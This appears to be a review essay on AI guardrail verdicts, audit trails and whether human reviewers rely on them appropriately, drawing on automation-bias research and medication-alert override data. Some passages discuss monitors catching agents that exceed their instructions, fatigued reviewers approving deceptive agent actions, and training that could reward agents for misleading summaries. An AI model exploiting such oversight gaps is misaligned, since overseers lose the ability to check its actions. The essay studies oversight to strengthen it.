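# Audit Trails for AI Guardrail Decisions and Whether Reviewers Trust the Verdicts

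## Guardrail verdicts, audit trails and appropriate reliance

An AI guardrail is a rule, a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) or a language model that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions against a safety policy. Its verdict is the decision it makes in a given case, which can be to allow, block, alter or refer to a person. Companies put guardrails around chatbots, coding assistants and software agents that carry out tasks for a user. An audit trail is a chronological record of these verdicts and of changes to the rules behind them, built so that anyone who checks it later can detect tampering.

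People who work with a guardrail often cannot see how it reaches its verdicts. They can accept a verdict, override it through a channel provided for that, or arrange their work to avoid the check. One hope behind audit trails is that people who can look up how a verdict was reached will accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Testing this claim about human behaviour requires understanding what a guardrail does to a request, how often its verdicts are wrong, and how to tell a person who judges verdicts well from one who merely agrees a lot.

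### The path of one request

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes how a guardrail screens requests to a model on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. When a customer sends a question to a company's chatbot, the guardrail checks it in parallel against every policy the company has configured, such as content filters, denied topics and word lists. If a check finds a violation, the customer gets a preset message and no answer from the model. Otherwise the model answers and the guardrail checks the answer too. The customer then receives the answer unchanged, with parts masked, or replaced by a preset message. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, which documents the company's own guardrail library, adds checks on retrieved documents, the course of the conversation and an agent's calls to outside tools.

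A check usually scores the text and compares the score with a threshold. The classifier in *GLiGuard* (2026) scores a prompt against several sets of labels at once: safe or unsafe, type of harm, and type of jailbreak (a trick for getting a model past its safety training). Where several labels can apply, it counts a label as present above 0.5. Fixed rules then merge the results. If the classifier picks any harm category or jailbreak strategy other than "benign", the rules mark the prompt unsafe, whatever its main safety score. Someone who looks only at the main score could therefore see no reason for a block. Guardrails made from language models give no such score by default, because they write out a verdict with the threshold fixed inside the model. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of a guardrail for a local language context, estimates a probability for each verdict to see how other thresholds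 would perform.

Some systems use two thresholds and treat the cases between them differently. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a gate blocks any prompt whose harmfulness score reaches the upper threshold and passes any prompt below the lower one. For a prompt in between, the model writes an answer and the guardrail, Jev, scores that answer without seeing the question. With thresholds at 0.30 and 0.90, 79 of the 774 prompts the model had answered would go to this extra check. The pipeline in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) also has a middle band, where the verdict is "escalate" and the prompt goes to a heavier model without a person seeing it.

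Amazon gives its customers a strength setting instead of a number. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives an example in which a guardrail set to "high" filter strength blocks a text even though it has only "low" confidence that the text is violent. A "detect" mode lets customers first review such findings without acting on them, and lower the strength if too many look wrong.

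An alteration can be as small as replacing the customer's address with the tag {EMAIL}, but it can also be much harder to notice. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic explained that when a safety classifier flags a biology request to its model Claude Fable 5, the less capable Opus 5 handles it instead. An earlier version caused trouble for outside testers in June. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, even professionals could not readily tell which model had answered them.

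In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) argues that "allow" and "deny" are too few outcomes for agents, which act as well as write. Tallam's scheme has six ways to interrupt an agent: pausing it, escalating to a person, narrowing its permissions, modifying the action, deferring it, or rolling it back. The last step is to record the outcome, and systems differ in how much they record. According to Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, documentation for a gateway between applications and AI models, the audit log names the guardrail and records the block or mask when the gateway itself runs the check. Guardrail activity also appears in a separate technical trace of the request.

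People who respond to guardrail verdicts have different powers. An operator runs the system and can change the guardrail's settings, while a reviewer accepts or rejects one verdict, or one proposed action, at a time. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Anthropic was acting as an operator, because it changed how the guardrail would treat later requests. A reviewer working through the same blocks could have released the mistaken ones without changing the rule. The person who sent the request may be neither an operator nor a reviewer. According to Anthropic's support page, a user who has turned off automatic model switching can edit a blocked message and try again, or send it to a less capable model, but neither step reverses the verdict.

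### How often a flag is right

Three figures describe a guardrail's errors. Recall is the share of harmful requests that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Positive predictive value is the share of its flags that are correct. Reviewers working through a queue of flags experience this last figure, because they don't see the harmless requests that passed.

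Take 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. A guardrail with 95% recall catches 950 of them and misses 50. If its false-positive rate is 2%, it also flags 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless requests. That makes 20,930 flags, of which 950 are correct: about 4.5%. The same guardrail is right about 98% of all requests. It is only the flags that are mostly wrong, and they are mostly wrong because harmless requests so greatly outnumber harmful ones. In general,

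positive predictive value = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of requests that are harmful. For half the flags to be correct at 0.1% prevalence, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1%.

Prevalence can matter more than the quality of the guardrail. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors that detect when agents go beyond their instructions. Its best monitor had 95.4% recall and a false-positive rate of 5.6%, nearly three times the rate in the example above, yet about 60% of its alerts were correct because 8.1% of the test cases were real violations. A pattern-matching monitor had 86% recall on the same cases, but it flagged 78% of the harmless ones, and 91% of its alerts were false. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tested the detection of bad citations in papers, found that at a prevalence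 of 2%, about 24 of every 25 entries flagged by the model GPT-5.1 were false alarms.

A test score is a poor guide to performance in a review queue unless it is calculated at a realistic prevalence of bad cases. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that try to predict unethical behaviour before it happens, sets prevalence at 8% and requires a useful monitor to catch at least three quarters of bad cases, with at least 70% of its flags correct. None of the models it evaluated met both requirements. The 8% is a proxy taken from the rate of malicious user queries, and prevalence in most deployments is a similar guess.

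Operators have reasons to tolerate some false alarms. Anthropic wrote at Fable 5's launch that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in under 5% of sessions. That figure covers all triggers and does not show how many were mistaken. *TWGuard* tracks the false-positive rate, citing experience running guardrails in which false alarms spoiled the product for users and added to maintenance work. False alarms may also wear down the people who read them, an effect known as alert fatigue.

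### Trust, reliance and how to measure them

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank client who may distrust an adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option, or trust the adviser but see that a particular piece of advice is wrong. Asking reviewers in a survey whether they trust a guardrail therefore doesn't show what they do with its verdicts. In one experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust ratings and their tendency to follow the AI's advice, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with it.

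Appropriate reliance means accepting a guardrail's verdicts when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Accepting a wrong verdict is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. An over-reliant reviewer may uphold a mistaken block, which denies a legitimate user an answer, or let a mistaken "allow" stand. Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, can cause over-reliance.

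Schemmer and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by having a person judge a case alone, then see the AI's advice and give a final judgment. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept the right answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. Both measures exclude cases where the first judgment and the advice agreed. If a reviewer thinks a message is harmful, sees that the guardrail blocked it and upholds the block, we can't tell whether she relied on the guardrail or on herself.

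The table below shows invented data for two reviewers who judge the same 100 requests. Both make the same first judgments, and each cell in the last two columns counts the cases where the reviewer's final decision matched the guardrail's verdict.

| First judgment | Guardrail's verdict | Cases | Reviewer A accepts | Reviewer B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 5 |
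| Right | Wrong | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 100 | 85 | 85 |

Reviewer A switched to the right verdict in 12 of 20 cases, so her relative AI reliance is 60%. She kept her own correct judgment against a wrong verdict in 7 of 10, so her relative self-reliance is 70%. Reviewer B's figures are 25% and 0%. A made 79 correct final decisions and B made 65. But both accepted 85 verdicts and overrode 15, so a manager who saw only those totals could not tell which reviewer was more accurate.

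Both measures are needed because it is easy to get a perfect score on just one. A reviewer who accepts every verdict scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and one who never changes her mind scores the reverse. Schemmer and colleagues also call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Reviewer A fails this stricter test by one case, since the guardrail alone was right 80 times.

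An override rate can be just as misleading. Of the 20,930 flags discussed earlier, 19,980 were false, so a perfect reviewer would override 95.5% of the flags. A reviewer who released everything without reading it would override 100%, only 4.5 percentage points more, but would let through all 950 harmful requests that the guardrail had caught. A reviewer who released 95.5% of the flags at random would match the perfect reviewer's rate exactly.

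People's scores on the two measures vary a good deal between experiments. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier, and chose the cases so that half the advice was wrong. Without explanations, people switched to correct advice 29.59% of the time and resisted wrong advice 71.87% of the time, so under-reliance was the bigger problem. When the interface highlighted the words that had influenced the classifier, the figures were 38.87% and 69.45%. The rise in switching to correct advice was borderline significant, the fall in resisting wrong advice was not significant, and the group still did not do reliably better with the AI than without it. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) instead found over-reliance, with people following the AI even when it was wrong. In that experiment, people who took longer over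 a decision resisted the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong.

That last result shows how a measure that covers only one kind of error can mislead. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) makes the general point that someone who strongly resists AI avoids bad advice but also misses useful corrections. A measure can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, which counted as an overall improvement in appropriate reliance, but rejection of wrong advice changed little, from 40.0% to 37.7%. The paper cautions against interpreting the overall improvement as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

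Researchers still often report simpler measures. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found each measure in eight of them. They point out that neither accounts for whether the advice was correct.

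These measures can be calculated in the same way for guardrails, but the typical scores probably do not carry over, since 20 of the 22 studies tested novices and a professional moderator may behave quite differently. If a review queue shows the verdict first, there is no independent first judgment to compare it with, so the queue's records can yield acceptance and override rates but neither of Schemmer and colleagues' measures. The right verdict is also harder to establish than in a study of whether hotel reviews are genuine or fake, because two careful people can disagree about whether a chemistry question breaks a safety policy.

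### Audit trails and the proposed remedies

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that an audit trail for a language model should also make tampering evident and link technical facts, such as which model version was running, to human decisions, such as approvals and waivers. They imagine a bank whose chatbot has steered a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To find out what went wrong, the bank needs to know which version answered, which settings were active, who approved them and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many current deployments, they write, these facts are scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads.

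*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats auditability as a principle for agents in general, meaning that authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. It says developers should build the logging, and the companies that deploy agents should configure and protect it. These measures help people investigate after the fact. There are three main proposals for how records might instead help a reviewer assess the verdict in front of her.

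A transformation log records what a guardrail changed, with the text or action before and after. With such a log, Fable 5's testers could have seen which model had answered. But a log that keeps the original text also stores the data that the guardrail removed. *PerceptFence* (2026), a filter for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, logs its policy decisions and actions but leaves out the raw text. This protects the user, but it prevents a reviewer from comparing the text before and after the change.

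Provenance is the record of where a piece of data or a decision came from and the steps it passed through. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that guardrails link each claim to the evidence for or against it, and each action to an authorised path and trusted inputs. For example, if an agent proposes to pay an invoice, a reviewer cannot tell from the account number alone whether it came from the company's supplier list or from an attacker's email. Provenance would show the source.

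A verdict is reproducible if running the recorded input again under the recorded configuration gives the same result. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a design in which fixed rules decide each case from recorded facts, so an outside party can re-run the policy and check the result. Verdicts from many commercial guardrails are harder to reproduce. AWS, for example, automatically updates the models behind its filters, so a company could get a different verdict on the same text a month later without changing its own settings. Reproducibility would let a reviewer rule out that kind of drift, but it would not show whether the rule was a good one. In the worked example, 19,980 of the 20,930 flags would be wrong even if all of them were reproducible.

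## Theories of why people ignore or defer to automated warnings

Researchers studied how people respond to automated warnings in cockpits, control rooms and factories long before AI guardrails existed. Their theories differ on why people wrongly ignore or defer to warnings, so they also differ on whether an audit trail would help. If reviewers ignore flags because checking takes too long, a longer record could lead them to ignore more. A record that names the reviewer might be enough to make them check if the reason is that nobody holds them to account.

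### Too much reliance, too little, and trust

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways automation goes wrong for the people who work with it. Misuse is relying on it too much, as when a reviewer upholds every guardrail block without reading it. Disuse is neglecting it, commonly after false alarms, as when a reviewer releases every block without reading it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how people will perform afterwards, leaving them whatever work the machine doesn't do. Both reviewers may be reacting to abuse by the company that designed their job, and giving them a better audit record would not change that job.

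Parasuraman and Riley blame many false alarms on designers who forget how rare the hazard is. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the same problem in cars.

Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) explains misuse and disuse through trust. People tend to rely on automation they trust, so they misuse it when they trust it more than its abilities justify and disuse it when they trust it less. Their trust also has to reflect how reliable the automation is at each kind of task. Suppose a guardrail is usually right about violent threats and usually wrong about chemistry homework. A reviewer who trusted all its verdicts moderately would release too many threats and uphold too many homework blocks.

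Lee and See say that to trust automation appropriately, people need to know how well it has performed, how it works and what its designers meant it for. An audit trail could supply all of this by recording past verdicts and how many were wrong, the rule behind the present verdict, and the policy that the rule serves. But they warn that making this information available does not ensure appropriate trust. In studies they review, trust often depended on surface features with no obvious link to a system's abilities. For example, people found websites that listed a physical address more credible. A detailed and tidy record might therefore raise trust in wrong verdicts as much as in right ones.

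Trust also depends on the pattern of errors. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and that people keep relying on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. So a record should help most when it shows that a guardrail's errors follow a pattern. Reviewers who learn that a guardrail blocks every mention of a certain painkiller can discount those blocks and still take the others seriously.

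But badly matched trust cannot explain every case of deference. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did simulated flight tasks, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not.

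These students underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average they thought its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. A record that corrected their estimate would have raised their trust in an aid they were already following too readily. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. Guardrail reviewers could likewise do better overall with the guardrail but worse in the cases it gets wrong.

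### The work that automation leaves over

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where designers automate what they can and leave the rest to operators. The operators have to watch for rare failures and take over when something unusual happens, using skills that have faded because the machine does the routine work. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A person approving an agent's commands has a somewhat different problem, because she sees plenty happening but almost all of it is harmless.

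Bainbridge doubted that keeping records keeps people alert. Plants traditionally made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Reviewers required to type a reason for every approval could likewise do so without thinking about the decision.

Bainbridge also thought that people can check a computer's decisions in detail only if the computer uses methods, and works at a speed, that they can follow. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to the step where the disagreement began. By this standard, a record of the fixed rules that combined a guardrail's results would be useful to a reviewer, but a classifier score alone would give the reviewer nothing to trace. Checking takes effort even when people can follow the method. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer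 help, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

### The cost of checking a flag

Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore automated advice altogether, which *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* calls the cry-wolf effect. This need not be a lapse of attention. A reviewer who has learned that most flags are wrong may be making sensible use of her time. Checking a flag pays when

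chance that the flag is correct × harm averted > cost of checking.

In the earlier queue of 20,930 flags, 950 (about 4.5%) were correct. Checking them all at five minutes each takes 1,744 hours, or about 110 minutes for every harmful request found. That is a good use of time if the request might have helped someone poison a water supply, but probably not if it was for a crude joke.

The calculation assumes that unchecked requests go through. If unchecked blocks stay in place, the reviewer is looking for mistaken blocks, and in this queue she would find one about every 5.2 minutes. The low share of correct flags then gives her a reason to check. Deferring to the guardrail makes sense only when its flags are nearly always right. If 99% were correct, she would spend 500 minutes for each mistaken block she found. The same reasoning can therefore lead people to ignore an unreliable warning and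 defer to a reliable one. Lee and See similarly suggest that operators who monitor automation imperfectly may be balancing the effort of monitoring against the probability of a failure.

Skipping a check may make sense for the reviewer and still be bad for everyone else. She spends her time on the check, while the harm from a missed error usually falls on someone she will never meet. If her pay or performance review depends on how many cases she closes, she has a reason to skip checks that the company would want her to make.

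An audit trail could change the calculation by making checks faster. At 30 seconds per check, finding a true case takes 11 minutes instead of 110. The trail could also help reviewers decide which flags to check. Suppose it shows which rule produced each flag, and one rule produced 2,000 flags, of which 600 were correct. Finding a true case takes about 17 minutes in that group and about 270 minutes among the other 18,930 flags. Reviewers could start with the productive rule and perhaps only sample the rest. On this account, a record that does neither should have no effect, and one that adds a minute to each check would raise the time per true case to 132 minutes.

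### Overload, repetition and the limits of attention

Alert fatigue may also come from overload or desensitisation, rather than from a judgment about which flags are worth checking. Overload means that people have more warnings than they have time or attention for, so they respond less well to all of them, including new ones. With desensitisation, people stop responding to a warning because they have seen it so often. This could happen even on a day with few warnings, and it might not affect how they respond to an unfamiliar one. Ancker and colleagues compared the two explanations in a 2017 study of clinical alerts.

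Outside such studies, desensitisation and overload are hard to separate. Before two trains collided in Washington, DC, in 2009, the control system had been sending dispatchers roughly 8,000 alerts a week about faulty track circuits. US investigators concluded that the alarms would have thoroughly desensitised the dispatchers, but the volume alone could also have overwhelmed them.

The difference affects how records should be designed. Attaching a record to every flag gives an overloaded reviewer even more to read. A desensitised reviewer might benefit from a record that draws her attention to what is new in the case, but if every record has the same layout and stock phrases, she will probably stop noticing the records too.

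Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models overload in a person who approves the actions of a coding agent. A guard scores each of 125 proposed actions for risk, lets those below a threshold run, and escalates the rest to the reviewer. The reviewer starts out perfect. Once she has passed her capacity, *C*, her reliability falls by two percentage points with each further case until it reaches 20%:

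r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of cases she has reviewed. With a capacity of 25, she reaches the bottom at her 65th case, and from then on she approves four out of five dangerous actions.

Dangerous actions get through if the guard escalates too little, or if it escalates so much that the reviewer gets tired and approves them. The table shows the best escalation rate in Turan's simulation for three levels of capacity.

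| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions missed at that rate | Dangerous actions missed if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan also calculated the lowest-penalty policy for a reviewer who never tires, counting 50 points for letting the worst kind of action run and one point for escalating a safe one. That policy was to escalate almost everything, so the advice to hold some cases back depends entirely on how Turan models the reviewer.

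Turan says that the result follows from the assumption that people tire, and nobody has fitted this curve to real reviewers. Turan's reviewer never takes a break, and when the guard escalates everything, she makes 60 of her 125 decisions after her reliability has reached its minimum. A false alarm tires her as much as a real danger, and she never learns that some kinds of flag are usually wrong. The miss rates are high partly because Turan chose hard and deceptive actions. I would not expect the percentages to hold anywhere else, but the model shows what a record would have to achieve. If it made cases so much easier to review that capacity rose from 25 to 50, the lowest possible miss rate would fall from 42% to 22%. If reading it took so much attention that capacity fell to 10, the miss rate would rise to 56%.

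### Whether oversight wears people down for good

The fatigue that Turan models should pass after a night's sleep. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that some of the damage lasts longer. They describe approval fatigue, in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to what they are approving. But like Bainbridge, they also think that people who hand work to automation lose the skills they need to oversee it. For instance, experienced developers who supervise coding agents come to treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do.

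They add a danger that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, training could reward agents for confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make the next reviewer's job even harder.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and richer audit logs are necessary, but argue that they won't solve the problem, because people need critical judgment to use them and heavy use of AI wears that judgment down. Logs also can't make up for a long shift or a reviewer's lack of subject knowledge, which call for breaks, rotation and training. Mitchell and colleagues also reject the objection that people will adapt as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to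 authorise as they happen. Their case for lasting damage is weaker than their case for fatigue, since it relies partly on self-reports and on early studies of other tasks, such as writing essays with a language model.

Some of their proposals would change the audit trail. They suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't sway them. This would also supply the first judgment that Schemmer and colleagues' measures need. They also suggest planting known errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would then stop trusting it. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted might avoid this problem, but they would have to be told quickly.

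### Cheaper checks, adjustable verdicts and accountability

If reviewers weigh the effort of checking a verdict against the benefit, an explanation should help only when it makes the verdict easier to check. Suppose a guardrail stops the invoice payment from the earlier example and gives only the reason "unusual payment". The reviewer still has to find out what is unusual about it. If the guardrail links to the email that the account number came from, she can check the verdict in seconds. The first explanation may sound just as convincing, so it could persuade her without helping her find an error. Experimenters have tested this theory by varying how hard an answer is to check.

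Another theory is that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test, and paid them more for accurate predictions. Most participants could choose between their own predictions and those of a statistical model, after learning that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use the model's predictions unchanged, only 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions, 73% did.

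In a second experiment, with 816 people online, even a little control over the model made people more likely to use it. Of those who could not change it, 47% chose to use it, compared with 68% of those who could adjust it by up to 2 percentiles and 71% of those who could adjust it by up to 5 or 10. People who could adjust the model also predicted more accurately, because more of them used it.

Dietvorst and colleagues' findings suggest that reviewers will accept a guardrail's verdicts more readily if they can correct them than if they can only read a log. But the study measured whether people chose to use a model, a choice they made once, before they started. It did not measure whether they could tell the model's good predictions from its bad ones. More use improved results because the model predicted better than the participants did. If 95.5% of a guardrail's flags are false, getting reviewers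 to accept more of them would be a mistake. The option to overrule 10 predictions is the closest match to a reviewer's power to override, because a reviewer can't adjust a block by two percentiles.

The same three researchers had found in 2015 that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they have also seen it outperform a human. This complicates Lee and See's advice to show people how automation has performed in the past. A record of a guardrail's errors could help reviewers match their trust to its accuracy, or lead them to reject a guardrail that performs better than they do.

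The remaining theory is that people check more carefully when they have to answer for their decisions. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task using an automated aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the experimenters had made accountable.

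Professional pilots responded differently when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put them through simulated flights in 1998. Making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Perhaps the experimenters could add little to the responsibility that a working pilot already feels. Guardrail reviewers could resemble either group. Accountability may affect a contractor who clears hundreds of flags a day more than it affects a pilot, but putting her name in a log will not necessarily make her feel responsible for what happens.

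Whether a reviewer checks a verdict also depends on what she is held accountable for. If she weighs the effort of checking against the harm of a mistake, accountability gives her more reason to check, because some of that harm now falls on her. But if she gets into trouble for releasing a harmful request and never for upholding a mistaken block, her safest course is to uphold every block, and the audit trail will have made her more deferential.

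The accounts are compatible, and several may be true of the same reviewer. They do make different predictions about audit trails:

| If reviewers go wrong because… | an audit trail should help when… | and fail or do harm when… |
|---|---|---|
| their trust doesn't match the guardrail's accuracy | it shows which kinds of verdict tend to be wrong | it looks thorough whether or not the verdict is right |
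| checking costs more than it is worth | it speeds up checks or shows which flags to check first | it only adds reading time |
| they have too many cases | it makes each case easier to review | it gives them more to read in every case |
| they have seen the same warning too often | it highlights what is new | every record looks alike |
| their skills have faded | it has them judge the case before they see the verdict | it assumes expertise they no longer have |
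| they have no control over the verdict | it comes with a way to correct mistakes | it shows them errors they can do nothing about |
| they don't have to answer for decisions | it makes them feel responsible for both kinds of error | they get blamed for only one kind |

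## Usage data on overrides, approvals and bypassed checks

Some of the longest-running logs of how people respond to automated warnings come from hospitals. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software compares it with the patient's record and may warn of an allergy, an unsuitable dose or a clash with another drug. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites override rates between 49% and 96%. Rates that high could mean that doctors ignore good warnings or that most of the warnings are bad, and someone has to check the patients' charts to find out which.

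### Medication alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides. Across the studies, doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, and experts judged 29.4% to 100% of those overrides appropriate. The experts, usually pharmacists or doctors, agreed on criteria based on published guidelines, then checked whether the doctor's reason for the override was acceptable.

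The type of alert made a large difference. The table shows four types from Nanji and colleagues' study of outpatients, one of the 23.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| Interaction between drugs | 60.2% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. If the judgments about which overrides were right hold for all the overrides, doctors wrongly overrode about 6% of all allergy alerts and 69% of all kidney alerts. A hospital that tracked only override rates would have missed this difference.

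Judgments about whether an override was appropriate depend on who makes them and how. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers drug-interaction alerts in primary care over the same three years as Nanji and colleagues' study, and doctors overrode about 60% of them in both. Experts judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in Nanji and colleagues' study, even though the sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. Different patients and alerts may explain some of that gap, and different criteria probably explain some too.

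Override rates for drug allergy alerts have risen. Topaz, Seger and colleagues, in *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records*, analysed 611,192 alerts at two Boston hospitals, where the rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, mention another study with a steeper rise, from 68.6% in 2001 to 81.2% in 2006, though the first figure comes from only 105 alerts. Doctors in Boston overrode 77.4% of alerts on first appearance and 89.7% of repeats, so a growing share of repeats could have raised the overall rate even if doctors had not become more careless.

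The newest figure is higher still. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that prescribers at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. Most of these alerts were probably false, and the hospital's records already held evidence against them. In 70% of cases the patient had taken the drug before, and in 52% the patient had taken it after the allergy was recorded.

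The small variation in the rate is more worrying. The Alabama prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of alerts about milder ones. They overrode 98.7% of alerts when the drug exactly matched the recorded allergy and 99% when it only belonged to the same group, while doctors in Boston overrode 74.6% and 89.1%. People who respond almost identically to every kind of alert are probably making little use of the information in the alerts.

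Doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023).

But doctors do heed some alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Between 2020 and 2024, doctors overrode only 37% of 2,361 such alerts, with rates from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients with a record of taking this kind of painkiller, and 4% (37 of 949) for everyone else. These doctors seem to have treated prior use as a reason to discount the warning, which is reasonable, although prior use does not prove the drug safe.

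### What an override log leaves out

An override log records which button someone pressed, but not why or whether they read the warning. It usually cannot show whether they were right, and it can be wrong about whether they followed the warning.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, read the medical records behind 382 alerts in a Seoul emergency department. According to the log, doctors overrode 200 alerts and heeded 182. But in many of the heeded cases, the doctor entered the same prescription again within 48 hours. When Park and colleagues counted these cases as overrides, the total rose to 355, so at least 155 of the 182 alerts logged as heeded had no lasting effect.

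Logs can also make people look less responsive than they are. *JAMIA*, a HealthExec news report on a study in the medical informatics journal of that name, describes clinicians who at first overrode 82% of 487 alerts but changed or stopped 47% of the drugs concerned within 24 hours. They would have made some of those changes anyway, but others may have been a delayed response to the warning.

Park and colleagues also judged whether each alert and each response was right. Only 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) were relevant to the patient, while 92.4% of the doctors' responses were appropriate. But doctors wrongly overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts and responded appropriately to only 13. A doctor who overrode every alert without reading any would have been right 92.7% of the time. The exact numbers are uncertain because Park and colleagues chose alerts that doctors often override, and their raters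 agreed only moderately about relevance and less about the responses. Still, when most of a guardrail's flags are false, reviewers' overall accuracy is likely to be a poor measure of how they handle the few correct ones.

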